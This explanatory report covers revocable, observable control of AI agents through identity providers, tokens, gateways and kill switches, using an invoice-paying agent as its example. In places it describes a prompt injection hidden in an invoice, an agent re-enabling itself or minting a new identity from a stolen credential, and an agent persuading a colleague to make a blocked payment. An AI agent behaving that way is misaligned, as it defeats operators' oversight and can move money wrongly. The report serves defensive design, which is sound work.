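# Revocable and observable control of AI agents through consoles and identity systems

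## What is an operator controlling, and with what?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any outside function the software can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a payments service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because agents act directly on the world. It also distinguishes them from traditional programs, which carry out fully specified procedures, because agents can adapt to instructions that leave out a good deal.

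Companies that run agents need to know what each agent can access and how to remove that access, as they do with employees. Many now manage agents the same way, by giving each one its own identity in a central system. The operator is the person or organisation that is responsible for running an agent and can administer its access. Operators register, watch, restrict and disable agents through an administrative interface called a console, which relies on two services. The identity provider records identities, checks credentials and issues access tokens, which are time-limited digital passes that an agent presents to a service with each request. The policy service holds the operator's rules about what each agent may do. The console, identity provider and policy service together form the control authority, which makes decisions about an agent's access. Revocation means withdrawing authority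 before it expires.

None of this equipment touches the model's reasoning. The operator controls which outside systems will accept the agent's requests.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's finance department runs an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads suppliers' invoices from a shared mailbox, matches them to purchase orders and pays the invoices through a payments service. When an invoice is in a foreign currency, the agent hands the conversion to a sub-agent, a second agent that does one part of the job. The main agent runs on a cloud server, and the sub-agent runs in a container (a self-contained software package) at another provider. The server, container, mailbox and payments service are all execution surfaces, places where an agent runs or acts.

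*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sorts the parties to such a workflow into five layers of authority. From top to bottom, these are the human (here the clerk who starts the weekly payment run), the company as operator, the main agent, the sub-agent and the tools. Delegation means that a person or agent passes some authority to another agent, and in a well-built system the authority shrinks at each step. The conversion sub-agent, for example, needs an amount and a currency but not the right to pay anyone. The mailbox fits awkwardly into this scheme because the agent needs permission to read it, but any stranger with the address can put text into it.

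*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between permissions, grants and approvals. A permission covers one specific operation or access. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. The finance department might grant its agent the power to pay listed suppliers up to €5,000 and require an approval above that. The paper also distinguishes having a tool from having the right to use it. An agent with the payments function on its tool list can call that function, but it may not be authorized to do so. A permission also does not carry over from one boundary to the next, so the right to read an invoice does not include the right to send it to an outside conversion service.

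### One payment, from request to record

An invoice for $5,000 arrives, and the sub-agent returns a figure of €4,300. The payment then goes through these steps:

1. The model produces a structured request to pay €4,300 to a certain account for a certain invoice. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet. The runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model and carries out its calls, picks the request up.
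2. The runtime needs an access token for the payments service. It presents the agent's credentials to the identity provider, which checks them, looks up the agent's registration and decides whether to issue a token.
3. The runtime sends the request, with the token, to an enforcement point, the component that allows or refuses a particular request. In this company it is a gateway in front of the payments service. Elsewhere the service may do the job itself.
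4. The gateway checks the token and submits the details of the payment to the policy service. The policy service decides. The gateway enforces the decision, either passing the request on or returning a refusal.
5. The payments service instructs the bank.
6. The identity provider logs the token it issued, the gateway logs the decision, and the payments service logs the transaction.

Security engineers call the component that decides whether to allow a call the policy decision point, and the component that enforces the decision the policy enforcement point. The operator writes the rules at the policy administration point, which here is the console. The model has none of these roles. Surapani and colleagues describe it as proposing a call, after which the rest of the system still has to establish who is asking, decide, enforce and record.

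Steps 2 and 4 both involve a decision, but they happen at different rates. The agent can use one token for many payments, so it may contact the identity provider once an hour and the gateway every minute. In a simpler set-up without the policy service, the gateway checks only that the token is genuine, current and valid for payments. Surapani and colleagues point out that the usual scopes, the labels for what a token can be used for, don't specify the recipient or the task. A token valid for "payments" would allow a payment to anybody.

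A full decision needs much more information. Their description of a tool call has seven parts: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegated authority, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. For the €4,300 payment, this includes knowing that the clerk started the run, that the grant stops at €5,000, and that the account number came from the company's supplier register, not the body of an email.

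Deciding, enforcing and recording can each fail while the other two work. If an operator marks the agent as disabled in the console but the gateway never checks that record, the payments continue. If the gateway refuses a payment without logging it, the money is protected but nobody knows about the attempt. Logging without enforcement gives the company an accurate record of the payments but does not stop them.

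### Why the control sits outside the agent

Suppose an invoice contains a line in white type, invisible to a human reader, that gives new bank details for the supplier and tells the agent to use them at once. This is a prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The operator can add a standing order to ignore bank details in emails. That may well help, but the order is also just text that the same model processes along with the invoice. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues conceded that a developer could not guarantee how its model would behave once others built on it. Three years later, Surapani and colleagues still assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious, and conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision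 and never the decision itself.

A gateway that compares the account number with the supplier register will refuse the payment whatever led the model to request it. Revocation doesn't depend on the model either, because it works by refusing the agent's token. A message telling the agent to stop can fail, since the model may misread it or give more weight to other input.

Chan and colleagues compare one kind of safeguard to driver training and the other to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. The comparison is helpful, though it understates how effective a good enforcement point can be. A payments service that rejects a request is closer to a locked gate than to a red light, which a driver can run.

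The gate works only if every action with an outside effect passes through an enforcement point, a condition called complete mediation. The agent must also be unable to control the gate. Shavit and colleagues proposed as a principle that an agent should be unable to halt or tamper with a user's attempt to shut it down. If the accounts-payable agent's own account had administrator rights in the console, the agent could re-enable itself.

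Even then, the gateway checks requests against rules and cannot independently verify the facts. A false invoice for €900 from a listed supplier falls within the grant, so the payment goes through. An agent can also use permitted actions to reach a forbidden result. The white paper describes an agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade a person to take the disallowed action. Here, the refused agent could email a colleague in finance and ask for a manual transfer. Outside control should therefore supplement work on the model's behaviour, and Chan and colleagues present the two as complementary.

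### Where the idea came from

The control of AI agents through identity systems follows the pattern of access management for staff. A company gives each employee an account, attaches rights to it and disables it when the employee leaves. Companies were issuing identities to bots, scheduled jobs and programs that call other programs long before they did so for language models. According to Surapani and colleagues, agents differ from this earlier software. A conventional service account belongs to a stable program that uses resources people chose in advance, whereas an agent picks its tools as it goes, based partly on material it has just read. The principles of complete mediation and least privilege (giving nobody more access than the task needs) come from classical computer security, and the review claims no new ones.

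The early proposals specific to agents were policy papers. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues suggested that each running agent could have a unique identifier, much like a business registration, tied to the person accountable for the agent. They wanted identification to stay optional in many circumstances, but outside parties could demand it where money or private data was at stake.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) then assessed identifiers together with real-time monitoring and activity logs. It also explained that the company running an agent for its users generally has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas an outside service sees only the traffic that concerns it. In the invoice example, the payments service would see the request for €4,300 but not the email that prompted it.

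Later the same year, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that such an identifier should refer to an instance, roughly one continuous session with one user. They chose the instance because two instances of the same product can behave differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. The ID they sketched combines a system identifier, shared by all instances of a product, with an identifier unique to the instance. It includes or links to attributes such as past incidents and the identifiers of any parent or descendant instances. They thought the benefits of requiring an ID were most likely to outweigh the drawbacks in settings such as large financial transactions.

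These papers offer arguments and scenarios but no trials, and the one on IDs recommended only limited experimentation. Their identifiers are mostly for banks, investigators and other outsiders who need to know whose agent they are dealing with. An operator's console applies the same identifiers to agents the company already runs. This is easier because a company can oversee its own agents without waiting for anyone else, whereas an ID meant for outsiders is of no use until they recognise it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, likewise proposes starting with agents inside enterprises and leaving outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

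### Four things that "stopping an agent" can mean

At 10:00 the accounts-payable agent obtains a one-hour token for the payments service. At 10:10 an accountant notices that the agent has been paying the wrong supplier since 9:40, and the operator presses "disable" in the console. Stopping the agent could mean refusing it new tokens, invalidating the tokens it holds, ending its process, or undoing its effects, and the console may do only the first of these.

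Refusing new tokens changes a record at the identity provider, so the runtime's next token request fails. But the token from 10:00 is valid until 11:00, and a gateway that checks only the token will pass payments for another fifty minutes. The exposure window, the time from the start of the unwanted activity until the agent's requests are refused, is then eighty minutes, most of it after the operator acted. Disabling an agent's identity also should not delete it. Surapani and colleagues give the identity four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that revocation preserves the audit records, which the accountant will want by the afternoon.

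If the operator also invalidates the token, the payment at 10:11 fails, provided the change reaches the gateway, which depends on the kind of token. Invalidating a token affects only the services that accept it. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues imagine a malfunctioning agent that spams forums and overloads websites. A website can revoke the agent's key and block its IP address, but the agent can still go to websites it has never used. Likewise, the accounts-payable agent may keep its access to the mailbox and continue writing to suppliers. Sometimes the operator wants only this limited effect. Shavit and colleagues treat halting one category of action, for instance by revoking financial credentials, as a separate measure from terminating the agent.

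Ending the process means killing the program on the cloud server. This doesn't require changing any tokens, and if they stay the same, a scheduler that restarts the program at 10:15 can give the agent back all the access it had. The sub-agent, in its container at another provider, may keep running. Chan and colleagues warned in the paper on visibility that stopping an agent can require stopping its sub-agents too, and that methods for determining when an agent had created one were lacking. A sudden end also leaves work half done. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent cut off after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting, and suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees what happened. If the process ends after the payments service has instructed the bank but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid, the next run may pay it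 again.

Undoing effects is a different kind of task, because by then the effects are in other people's systems, and some are still pending. In-flight work covers the tasks, queued messages and reservations that an agent has started and that can still take effect. For example, a transfer that the payments service has scheduled for tomorrow can go out without further action by the agent. Zhou and Zhang note that a queued message can outlast the approval behind it, and that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan.

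Completed payments are harder to undo, and the operator has to call the bank about the money that left between 9:40 and 11:00. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which are mechanisms for voiding or reversing an agent's actions, and observe that banks already void fraudulent transactions. They expect some resistance from those who would have to carry out the reversals, since merchants cannot easily predict demand if their orders may be undone. They also worry that easy reversal would make users monitor their agents less carefully. Other effects cannot be reversed. Chan and colleagues give the example of physical harm, and an email that disclosed a supplier's bank details to the wrong person is almost as hard to undo.

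## How does an agent get an identity that an operator can withdraw?

The operator can disable the accounts-payable agent without locking out anyone else only if the agent has its own identity. If the finance department had given it the clerk's password, the payments service could not tell the two apart, and locking out the agent would lock out the clerk. A key shared by several programs causes the same problem, because to stop one program the operator has to replace the key for all of them.

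An agent gets and uses a separate identity in four steps:

1. An administrator registers the agent, creating a record at the identity provider with an identifier, a name, an accountable person and a set of permissions. Services should go by the identifier, since the name can change.
2. The agent's runtime proves that it belongs to that record. It may send a secret string, sign a message with a private key, or present a statement from the cloud platform that hosts it. Anyone who copies a secret string can use it from anywhere. A private key can stay on one machine, and a platform's statement spares the operator from storing a long-lived secret at all.
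3. If the proof holds and the record is not disabled, the identity provider signs an access token for a particular service.
4. Each time the runtime uses the token, the enforcement point checks its signature, expiry time, intended service and permissions.

Step 2 is authentication, while deciding what the agent may do is authorization. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because each corresponds to a different failure. For example, a payments service may be able to verify that a request came from the accounts-payable agent without being able to tell whether the clerk asked for the payment.

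The operator can prevent the agent from getting another token by disabling the record, removing the key, or setting a rule against issuing tokens. Identity systems differ mostly in what they accept as proof and in whether the agent makes the request on a person's authority.

### A directory entry for each agent

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity provider for organisations. Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft says is now generally available, extends it to agents. Each organisation has its own section of the Entra directory, called a tenant.

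The central object is the agent identity blueprint, which defines one kind of agent. Suppose the company runs a copy of the accounts-payable agent for each of three subsidiaries. An administrator creates one blueprint and uses it to create three agent identities. Each has its own identifier and can have its own permissions and sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. Entra also creates a blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint inside the tenant and appears in the audit log when the blueprint creates an identity. A software vendor can publish one blueprint to many customers, but the agent identities made from it stay in each customer's tenant.

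The agent identities hold no passwords, keys or certificates. Microsoft puts the credentials on the blueprint, so getting a token takes two requests. The service that runs the agents first presents the blueprint's credential and receives an intermediate token, which Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* labels T1. It then uses T1 to request an access token for one agent identity. Microsoft prefers a managed identity as the blueprint's credential. Azure attaches the managed identity to a cloud resource and replaces its keys automatically. Microsoft advises against secret strings in production.

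Microsoft writes in one sentence of its description of blueprints that each agent has its own credentials, but this contradicts the rest of the documentation and is probably a mistake. Semperis, a security company that has examined the system in detail, reports that Entra's API rejects any attempt to add a credential to an agent identity.

This arrangement lets an administrator stop one agent or a whole class. Every token request names one agent identity and depends on one blueprint, so Entra checks two records. If the administrator disables the French subsidiary's agent, Entra issues it no more tokens and the other two keep paying invoices. Disabling the blueprint stops all three, which is useful if the problem comes from something they share, such as a bad software update. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes access rules that refuse tokens to every agent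 identity across the whole tenant, including new ones, without changing any of the records. Microsoft recommends running such a rule in report-only mode first to see what it would block.

Agent identities can also inherit permissions from their blueprint. An administrator marks a service's permissions as inheritable and grants them to the blueprint principal. Every present and future agent identity made from that blueprint then receives them. An agent's token combines these inherited permissions with any the administrator granted to that agent directly. Semperis found that the test version of Microsoft's interface showed the inherited permissions but the stable version did not. An administrator who checks an agent's permissions with a tool built on the stable version may therefore see fewer than the agent has.

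The blueprint can only create and remove agent identities in the tenant, and agents can do neither. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) lists permissions that Entra does not grant to any agent identity, including the rights to create identities and manage other applications. A disabled agent should therefore be unable to register a replacement. However, if the agent's tools can read the memory or files where the runtime keeps the blueprint's credential, a hijacked agent could use it to create another agent identity, which would inherit the blueprint's permissions. The credential should be kept in a separate process that the model's tools cannot reach.

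Some services accept only user accounts. An agent that needs its own mailbox or a place in a Teams channel can have a second record, the agent's user account, which Entra pairs one-to-one with the agent identity. According to Semperis, nobody can change the pairing afterwards. Rencore, which sells governance software, flags agents whose user account is disabled while the identity is still enabled. Such an agent has lost its mailbox but can still get tokens and act through its application permissions, so the accounts-payable agent would keep making payments.

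The other problem is that Microsoft built the new account type on top of the ordinary user type, so every restriction on it needs a separate check in every part of Entra that handles users. Microsoft's documentation ruled out privileged administrator roles for these accounts, but Semperis assigned them 3 of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged, including AI Administrator. Semperis sells protection for Entra, so it has an interest in such findings, but it names the roles, and another administrator can repeat the test.

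### An identity proved by the machine

Entra prefers managed identities because a program that proves its identity with a secret must first receive that secret safely, which usually requires another secret. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that avoids this problem by deriving a program's identity from facts about where and how it runs. SPIRE is the best-known software that implements it. Neither was designed for AI agents, and operators had long used both for ordinary cloud software.

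In SPIFFE, each program has an identifier that consists of a trust domain, usually the organisation, and a path, such as "finance/accounts-payable". An administrator registers the identifier with a central SPIRE server, together with the conditions that a process must meet to receive it. A small SPIRE program also runs on each host. (SPIRE's name for this program is "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.)

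The SPIRE server checks the host first. When the local program starts on the company's cloud server, it sends evidence that the cloud provider can confirm, such as a signed document that identifies the virtual machine. On the company's own hardware, the evidence might come from a security chip. After verifying the machine's identity, the SPIRE server sends it only the registrations that belong there, so a compromised web server cannot get the identity of the accounts-payable agent.

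SPIRE checks the process on the host. The agent's runtime connects to the local SPIRE program and requests an identity without presenting any credential. The local program queries the operating system to find out which process is at the other end of the connection, and looks up attributes such as the user account it runs under, the program file or the container image. If these match the registered conditions, the runtime receives an identity document, which is either a certificate with a matching private key or a signed token. For a certificate, the local program creates the key on the host and the server signs the certificate, so the private key never crosses the network.

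By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens last five minutes. The local program renews the certificate about halfway through its life. The operator withdraws the identity by deleting the registration or removing the host, which stops renewal. Certificates and tokens already issued remain valid until they expire.

A SPIFFE document establishes which program is running and where. It does not specify what the program may do, so the payments service still needs rules for that, or the runtime can exchange the document for an ordinary access token from an identity provider. The document also does not reflect what the model has read, so the accounts-payable agent has the same identity before and after it opens the invoice with the hidden bank details. If one process runs the agent's sessions for all three subsidiaries, the sessions share one identity, and the operator cannot withdraw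 it from just one of them. This is partly why Chan and colleagues wanted an identifier for each session. To get that from SPIFFE, the company would have to run each session in a separate process or container and register them as distinct.

The conversion sub-agent runs at another provider, where the company's SPIRE server may have no local program. Two trust domains can accept each other's identity documents by exchanging the public keys that verify them. The company's gateway can then recognise the sub-agent and can still refuse it, but only the other provider can stop renewing its identity.

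### Authority that a person delegates

So far the agent has acted in its own name. But the clerk starts the weekly payment run, and the agent's requests to the payments service may need to include that fact. This is usually done with OAuth, a family of standards that let a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published an OAuth extension called token exchange as RFC 8693 in 2020. It lets an agent present one token to the identity provider and get a different one back. The request can carry a subject token, for the person whose authority the agent wants to use, and an actor token, for the agent itself. It can also specify the target service and the permissions requested. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token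 identifies only the person, so the receiving service cannot tell that an agent is acting for them. In delegation, the token identifies both, so the service can refuse the agent and still accept the person.

When the accounts-payable agent exchanges the clerk's token at 10:00, the new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | company identity provider | who issued the token |
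| sub | clerk-0417 | the subject, whose authority the agent uses |
| act | sub: ap-agent-02 | the actor, here the agent |
| aud | payments-service | the only service that should accept the token |
| scope | payments.create | the permission |
| iat | 10:00 | time of issue |
| exp | 11:00 | time of expiry |
| jti | 7f3a91 | a unique number for this token |

The identity provider signs the whole set of fields, so the agent cannot change one without invalidating the signature. The policy service keeps the €5,000 limit, which is not among the fields. If the agent ran on a schedule with no clerk involved, "sub" would contain the agent's identifier and there would be no "act".

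Auth0, an identity company owned by Okta, uses "sub" and "act" in this way and adds fields that mark the subject as a user and the client as an AI agent. Microsoft has its own optional fields for recognising agents, such as "xms_act_fct". A payments service that accepts tokens from both providers has to handle both sets of fields.

The sub-agent can get its authority through another token exchange. The main agent presents its own token and requests one that only the conversion service will accept and that permits only conversion. The new token's "act" field names the sub-agent, and a second "act" nested inside it names the main agent. Under RFC 8693, services must base access decisions on the subject and the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only, so the chain records who passed authority to whom but services don't enforce anything along it. Withdrawing authority down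 such a chain is a separate problem.

RFC 8693 leaves it to the identity provider to make the second token narrower than the first. Some research systems build the narrowing into the token. Zhou and Zhang describe one, CAPMAS, which uses tokens called Macaroons. Any holder can add restrictions to a Macaroon but nobody can remove them, so a sub-agent cannot pass on more access than it received. But as they note, the choice of the original scope may depend on a model, and cryptography does not help if that scope is too broad.

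*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version of delegation on top of OAuth and its sign-in extension, OpenID Connect. It uses separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. The agent's token describes the software and its properties, while the delegation token links the user to the agent and sets out what the user has allowed. Because the tokens are separate, the company could end the clerk's delegation and leave the agent working for others, or disable the agent for everyone. The paper also suggests letting users state limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into formal rules that people can inspect. This translation is fragile. "Pay the usual suppliers" could mean the supplier register or everyone the company paid last month, so somebody has to check which meaning the rule uses. The paper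 is a design proposal and does not report on a deployment.

In Microsoft's design for delegation in Entra, the clerk signs in through an ordinary client application, which gets a token addressed to the blueprint. The agent's service presents that token together with T1 and receives a token with the clerk as subject and the agent as actor. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of Microsoft's documentation, records a clarification that tenant-wide rules aimed at agent identities do not apply to these delegated requests, because the subject is the user. Blocking "all agent identities" therefore would not stop the clerk's payment run. An administrator could stop it by disabling the agent's own record or by using a different rule that blocks users from signing in to agents.

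### Delegation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client, part of the program around the model, calls them. MCP's authorization rules date from July 2026 and were still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), a vendor of sign-in software. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP server checks tokens, and a separate authorization server issues them.

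If the payments service offered its functions through MCP, the first connection would go as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and returns the location of a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred method is a web address that serves as the client's identifier and leads to a description of it. The older method, in which any client could register itself on the spot, is still available but deprecated.
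3. The clerk signs in through a browser and approves the access. The authorization server sends back a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and specifies which MCP server the token is for. It also proves that it began the process, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was meant for it.

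The last check prevents a token for a harmless tool from working at the payments service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server to pass the client's token on to another service. If the payments server needs to call the bank, it must get a separate token from the bank's authorization server. Each connection then has its own token, so the operator can cut one without cutting the others. But disabling the agent's token for the payments server does not disable that server's token for the bank.

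Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program beside the client gets its credentials from its environment, often from a key in a settings file. Even for web servers, the identifier in step 2 belongs to the client program, so the server can't distinguish between two agents running in the same program unless the operator adds something like the "act" field. Zhou and Zhang observe that MCP's permissions are also the usual coarse scopes.

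When the clerk approves the connection, the company also has little control. Fifty employees can approve fifty connections, and the administrator may have to find them one by one. Auth0 (2026) describes a newer extension, Cross App Access, as moving authorization from the individual to the organisation. The company's identity provider decides whether an agent may connect to an application for a given employee, and the application exchanges the provider's signed statement for a token. The operator can then end all fifty connections with one change if the application supports the extension.

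### Who holds the secret

Many services issue a long-lived key and accept any request that carries it, instead of accepting tokens from a company's identity provider. Much of the control described so far doesn't apply to an agent that holds such a key. Disabling the agent in the console has no effect on the key, because the service doesn't check the console. A prompt injection might also get the agent to print the key in an email, and the attacker could then use the key without the agent.

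A credential broker keeps the payments key away from the agent. The runtime sends its request to the broker with a short-lived token that proves the agent's identity. The broker checks the token and the rules, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the result. To withdraw access, the operator tells the broker to stop serving that agent. Nobody has to change the key, and other agents that use it through the broker keep their access.

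Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs of this sort. In MiniScope, an intermediary handles requests throughout a session and never shows the agent a reusable credential. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. The credential holder checks the approval and then carries out exactly that operation itself, so an agent with approval to pay €4,300 to one supplier cannot use that approval to pay another.

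"Broker" can also mean a service that keeps a key in a vault and gives it to the agent's code on demand. This is better than keeping the key in a settings file, because the operator can see who fetched it and can refuse the next request. But once the code has the key, the operator must replace it or wait for it to expire. A broker that makes the call itself never gives the agent the key. However, every request must then pass through the broker, which holds many agents' secrets, and the agent must not have its own key for reaching the service directly.

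The large vendors have made different choices about agent identity. Okta lists agents in the same directory as employees and assigns each agent a human owner. Its gateway then verifies the agent, supplies credentials and logs each tool call, according to Okta's marketing page *Give every AI agent an identity*. Okta warns in the small print that some of the features may not be available yet.

Amazon's AgentCore Identity, introduced in 2025, gives each agent an identity and stores users' tokens and service keys in a vault. The agent's code can fetch a credential from the vault, or a separate gateway can attach it to outgoing calls, so the developer's design determines which credentials the agent holds. Google introduced identities based on SPIFFE the same year for agents on its own managed service. An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, but Google ties these agents' tokens to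 their certificates, so a stolen token is useless without the matching private key.

Microsoft's directory, Entra, can also cover agents that run elsewhere. Microsoft's guides for Amazon's and Google's clouds describe either running a helper program beside the agent to obtain Entra tokens for it, or having Entra accept the other cloud's proof of identity. The company could therefore keep the main agent and the sub-agent in one directory, even though they run at different providers. Disabling them there has an effect only if the services they call accept Entra's tokens rather than some other credential.

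### Registered, active, suspended, retired

An agent's identity outlasts any single token. Surapani and colleagues distinguish four states that it passes through. A registered agent has a record, an owner and perhaps permissions, but is not yet in use. An active agent can get tokens. A suspended agent keeps its record but cannot get tokens. A retired agent is permanently out of use, and the operator removes its permissions and credentials. Products use other names for these states. In Entra, an administrator suspends an agent by disabling it and normally retires it by deleting it.

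Suspending an agent must leave its record in place, partly because readers need the record to interpret the logs. The payments service logs only an identifier for the agent, such as ap-agent-02, while the record shows what the agent was, who was responsible for it and what it could do.

The operator may also have been wrong, since the supplier that the accountant didn't recognise could be new. A disabled agent can resume work with the same identifier and permissions. If the agent was deleted, its replacement has a new identifier, and an administrator has to grant its permissions again and update every rule that mentioned the old identifier.

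When an administrator deletes an Entra blueprint, a background task deletes the agent identities made from it, but Microsoft warns that hours or days can pass before the task runs. An administrator can restore the deleted objects for 30 days. If the task has already run, restoring the blueprint principal does not restore the agent identities, and the administrator must restore each one separately. After 30 days the deletion is permanent, so a company that needs to keep evidence for longer should export the records or disable the agent instead of deleting it.

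Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether deletion removes the paired user accounts. One page includes them in the automatic clean-up, while another states that they remain in the tenant, unable to authenticate, until someone deletes them by hand. An administrator who retires an agent should check whether the account still exists.

Suspension can also happen automatically. Entra Diff describes a trial policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An agent that only prepares the year-end accounts would be disabled every spring, but its owners would have a year to notice the mistake before the agent was deleted. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) notes that sponsors can disable an agent but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it.

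## What happens when an operator revokes an agent, and how long does it take?

Disabling the accounts-payable agent at 10:10 stops it from getting new tokens, but it still has the one it got at 10:00. How long that token keeps working depends on how the gateway in front of the payments service checks it.

### Why a token can outlive its withdrawal

The agent's token is self-contained, with signed fields for the clerk, the agent and the expiry time. The gateway already has the identity provider's public key, and everything else it needs is in the token, so it can check the token without contacting anyone. Disabling the agent does not change the token, so the check gives the same result at 10:11 as it did at 10:09.

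A reference token is a string with no readable content, so the gateway has to send it to the identity provider, which looks it up and returns what it permits and whether it is still valid. Once the operator revokes the token, the next lookup fails and the gateway refuses the payment. If the gateway requests a lookup every time, revocation takes effect almost immediately. If it stores answers to save lookups, a revoked token keeps working until the stored answer expires.

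Entra issues self-contained access tokens, so an attacker can keep using one after an administrator disables the compromised user's account. The administrator can also cancel the account's refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials that a client exchanges for new access tokens. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, an article on the security company ERNW's Insinuator blog, explains that the attacker then can't renew access but can use an existing access token for up to 90 minutes. Microsoft also warns administrators that revoking a user's access may not take effect immediately.

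### Ways to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to issue shorter-lived tokens. If an operator disables an agent at a random moment in the life of a one-hour token, the token has half an hour left on average and an hour at worst. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to two and a half minutes. But the agent then needs twelve times as many tokens, and it stops working sooner if the identity provider goes down. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. The inconvenience to users matters less for an agent, because its runtime can renew a token without interrupting anyone, but the load on the identity provider is the same.

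OAuth also has a standard, RFC 7009, for cancelling a token early. The client sends the token to a revocation address at the identity provider, which marks it as cancelled but doesn't pass the message on. A gateway that uses reference tokens will get the new status at its next lookup, but a gateway that checks self-contained tokens locally will keep accepting the cancelled token. RFC 7009 also relies on the client to send the message, and here the client is the runtime of the agent that the operator is trying to stop. The operator would normally cancel the token through the console instead, but the cancellation would still have to reach the gateway.

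RFC 7662 standardises the lookup, which it calls introspection. Each request needs an extra query, so an agent that makes one payment every two seconds would cause 1,800 queries an hour. If the gateway kept each answer for 30 seconds, it would need only 120 queries an hour, but up to 15 payments could go through after the operator had cancelled the token.

Entra supports neither standard. According to Insinuator, Microsoft left out introspection because a query for every call would use too many resources and would not scale. That argument is good for an email service with enormous traffic but weaker for a company's own payments gateway, where a wrong payment does far more harm than an extra query. Another proposal would have let services regularly download a list of revoked tokens, but the draft expired without becoming a standard.

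The remaining approach is for the identity provider to notify services when something changes, so that they don't have to query it. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for exchanging security messages of this kind, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) deals with changes that affect access. Microsoft based a feature of Entra on this profile, called it continuous access evaluation, and made it generally available in January 2022. A revocation then works as follows:

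1. The client requests a token from Entra and declares that it can handle a refusal before the token expires.
2. Entra issues a token with a field that records this.
3. An administrator disables the account, and Entra sends an event message to the service.
4. The client presents its token. The service checks the signature and expiry time as usual, and then looks for events about that account.
5. The service finds the event, refuses the request and sends the client back to Entra for a new token.
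6. Entra checks the account again and refuses.

The declaration in step 1 is necessary because an older client keeps sending its stored token until it expires. Such a client could not handle the refusal in step 5.

A service can also send messages in the other direction, for example to report that a client has moved to a different network. Some services keep their own copies of the rules about permitted networks, so they can refuse a request from any other network without waiting for a message.

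Other vendors plan to use the same standards for agents. SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reports that 12 vendors, including Amazon's cloud business and Google Cloud, formed the Blueprint Alliance in September 2026 to develop a common design for agent security. SC Media's *Okta*, a later article about the alliance, reports that its members have committed to making their products work together through Shared Signals and CAEP. One of the alliance's principles is that containment should be instant and reversible. This is still an aim, so an operator has to check what each product does today.

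### Okta's kill switch

Okta calls its method of stopping an agent a kill switch. In June 2026, its support documentation described three manual steps, in which the administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the tokens. Disabling the server stops every agent that gets its tokens from it.

After the three steps, the agent cannot get new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, even when the agent breaks a policy or behaves strangely. Okta advised customers who need a fast response to set up alerts in their security monitoring system and keep written instructions for the staff who respond. It had put automatic triggers on its product roadmap.

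Okta's marketing promised much more than this. In March 2026, Okta announced Universal Logout for AI Agents and claimed that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent deviated from its task. Six months later, SC Media still described a broader kill switch as planned. It would revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent. The leftover tokens would then stop working, at least at services that check with Okta or receive its messages, but an administrator would still have to deactivate the agent.

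The automatic triggers do not seem to have shipped. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party compilation, lists none for September to November 2026, though it does list a new way to revoke the sessions of customer-facing agents. This is only weak evidence, because the compilation can miss releases.

### Disabling an agent in Entra

In Entra, an administrator with the Agent ID Administrator role opens the list of agent identities, selects one and presses "Disable". The same steps disable a blueprint. Microsoft's instructions for its China cloud still gave these steps in September 2026.

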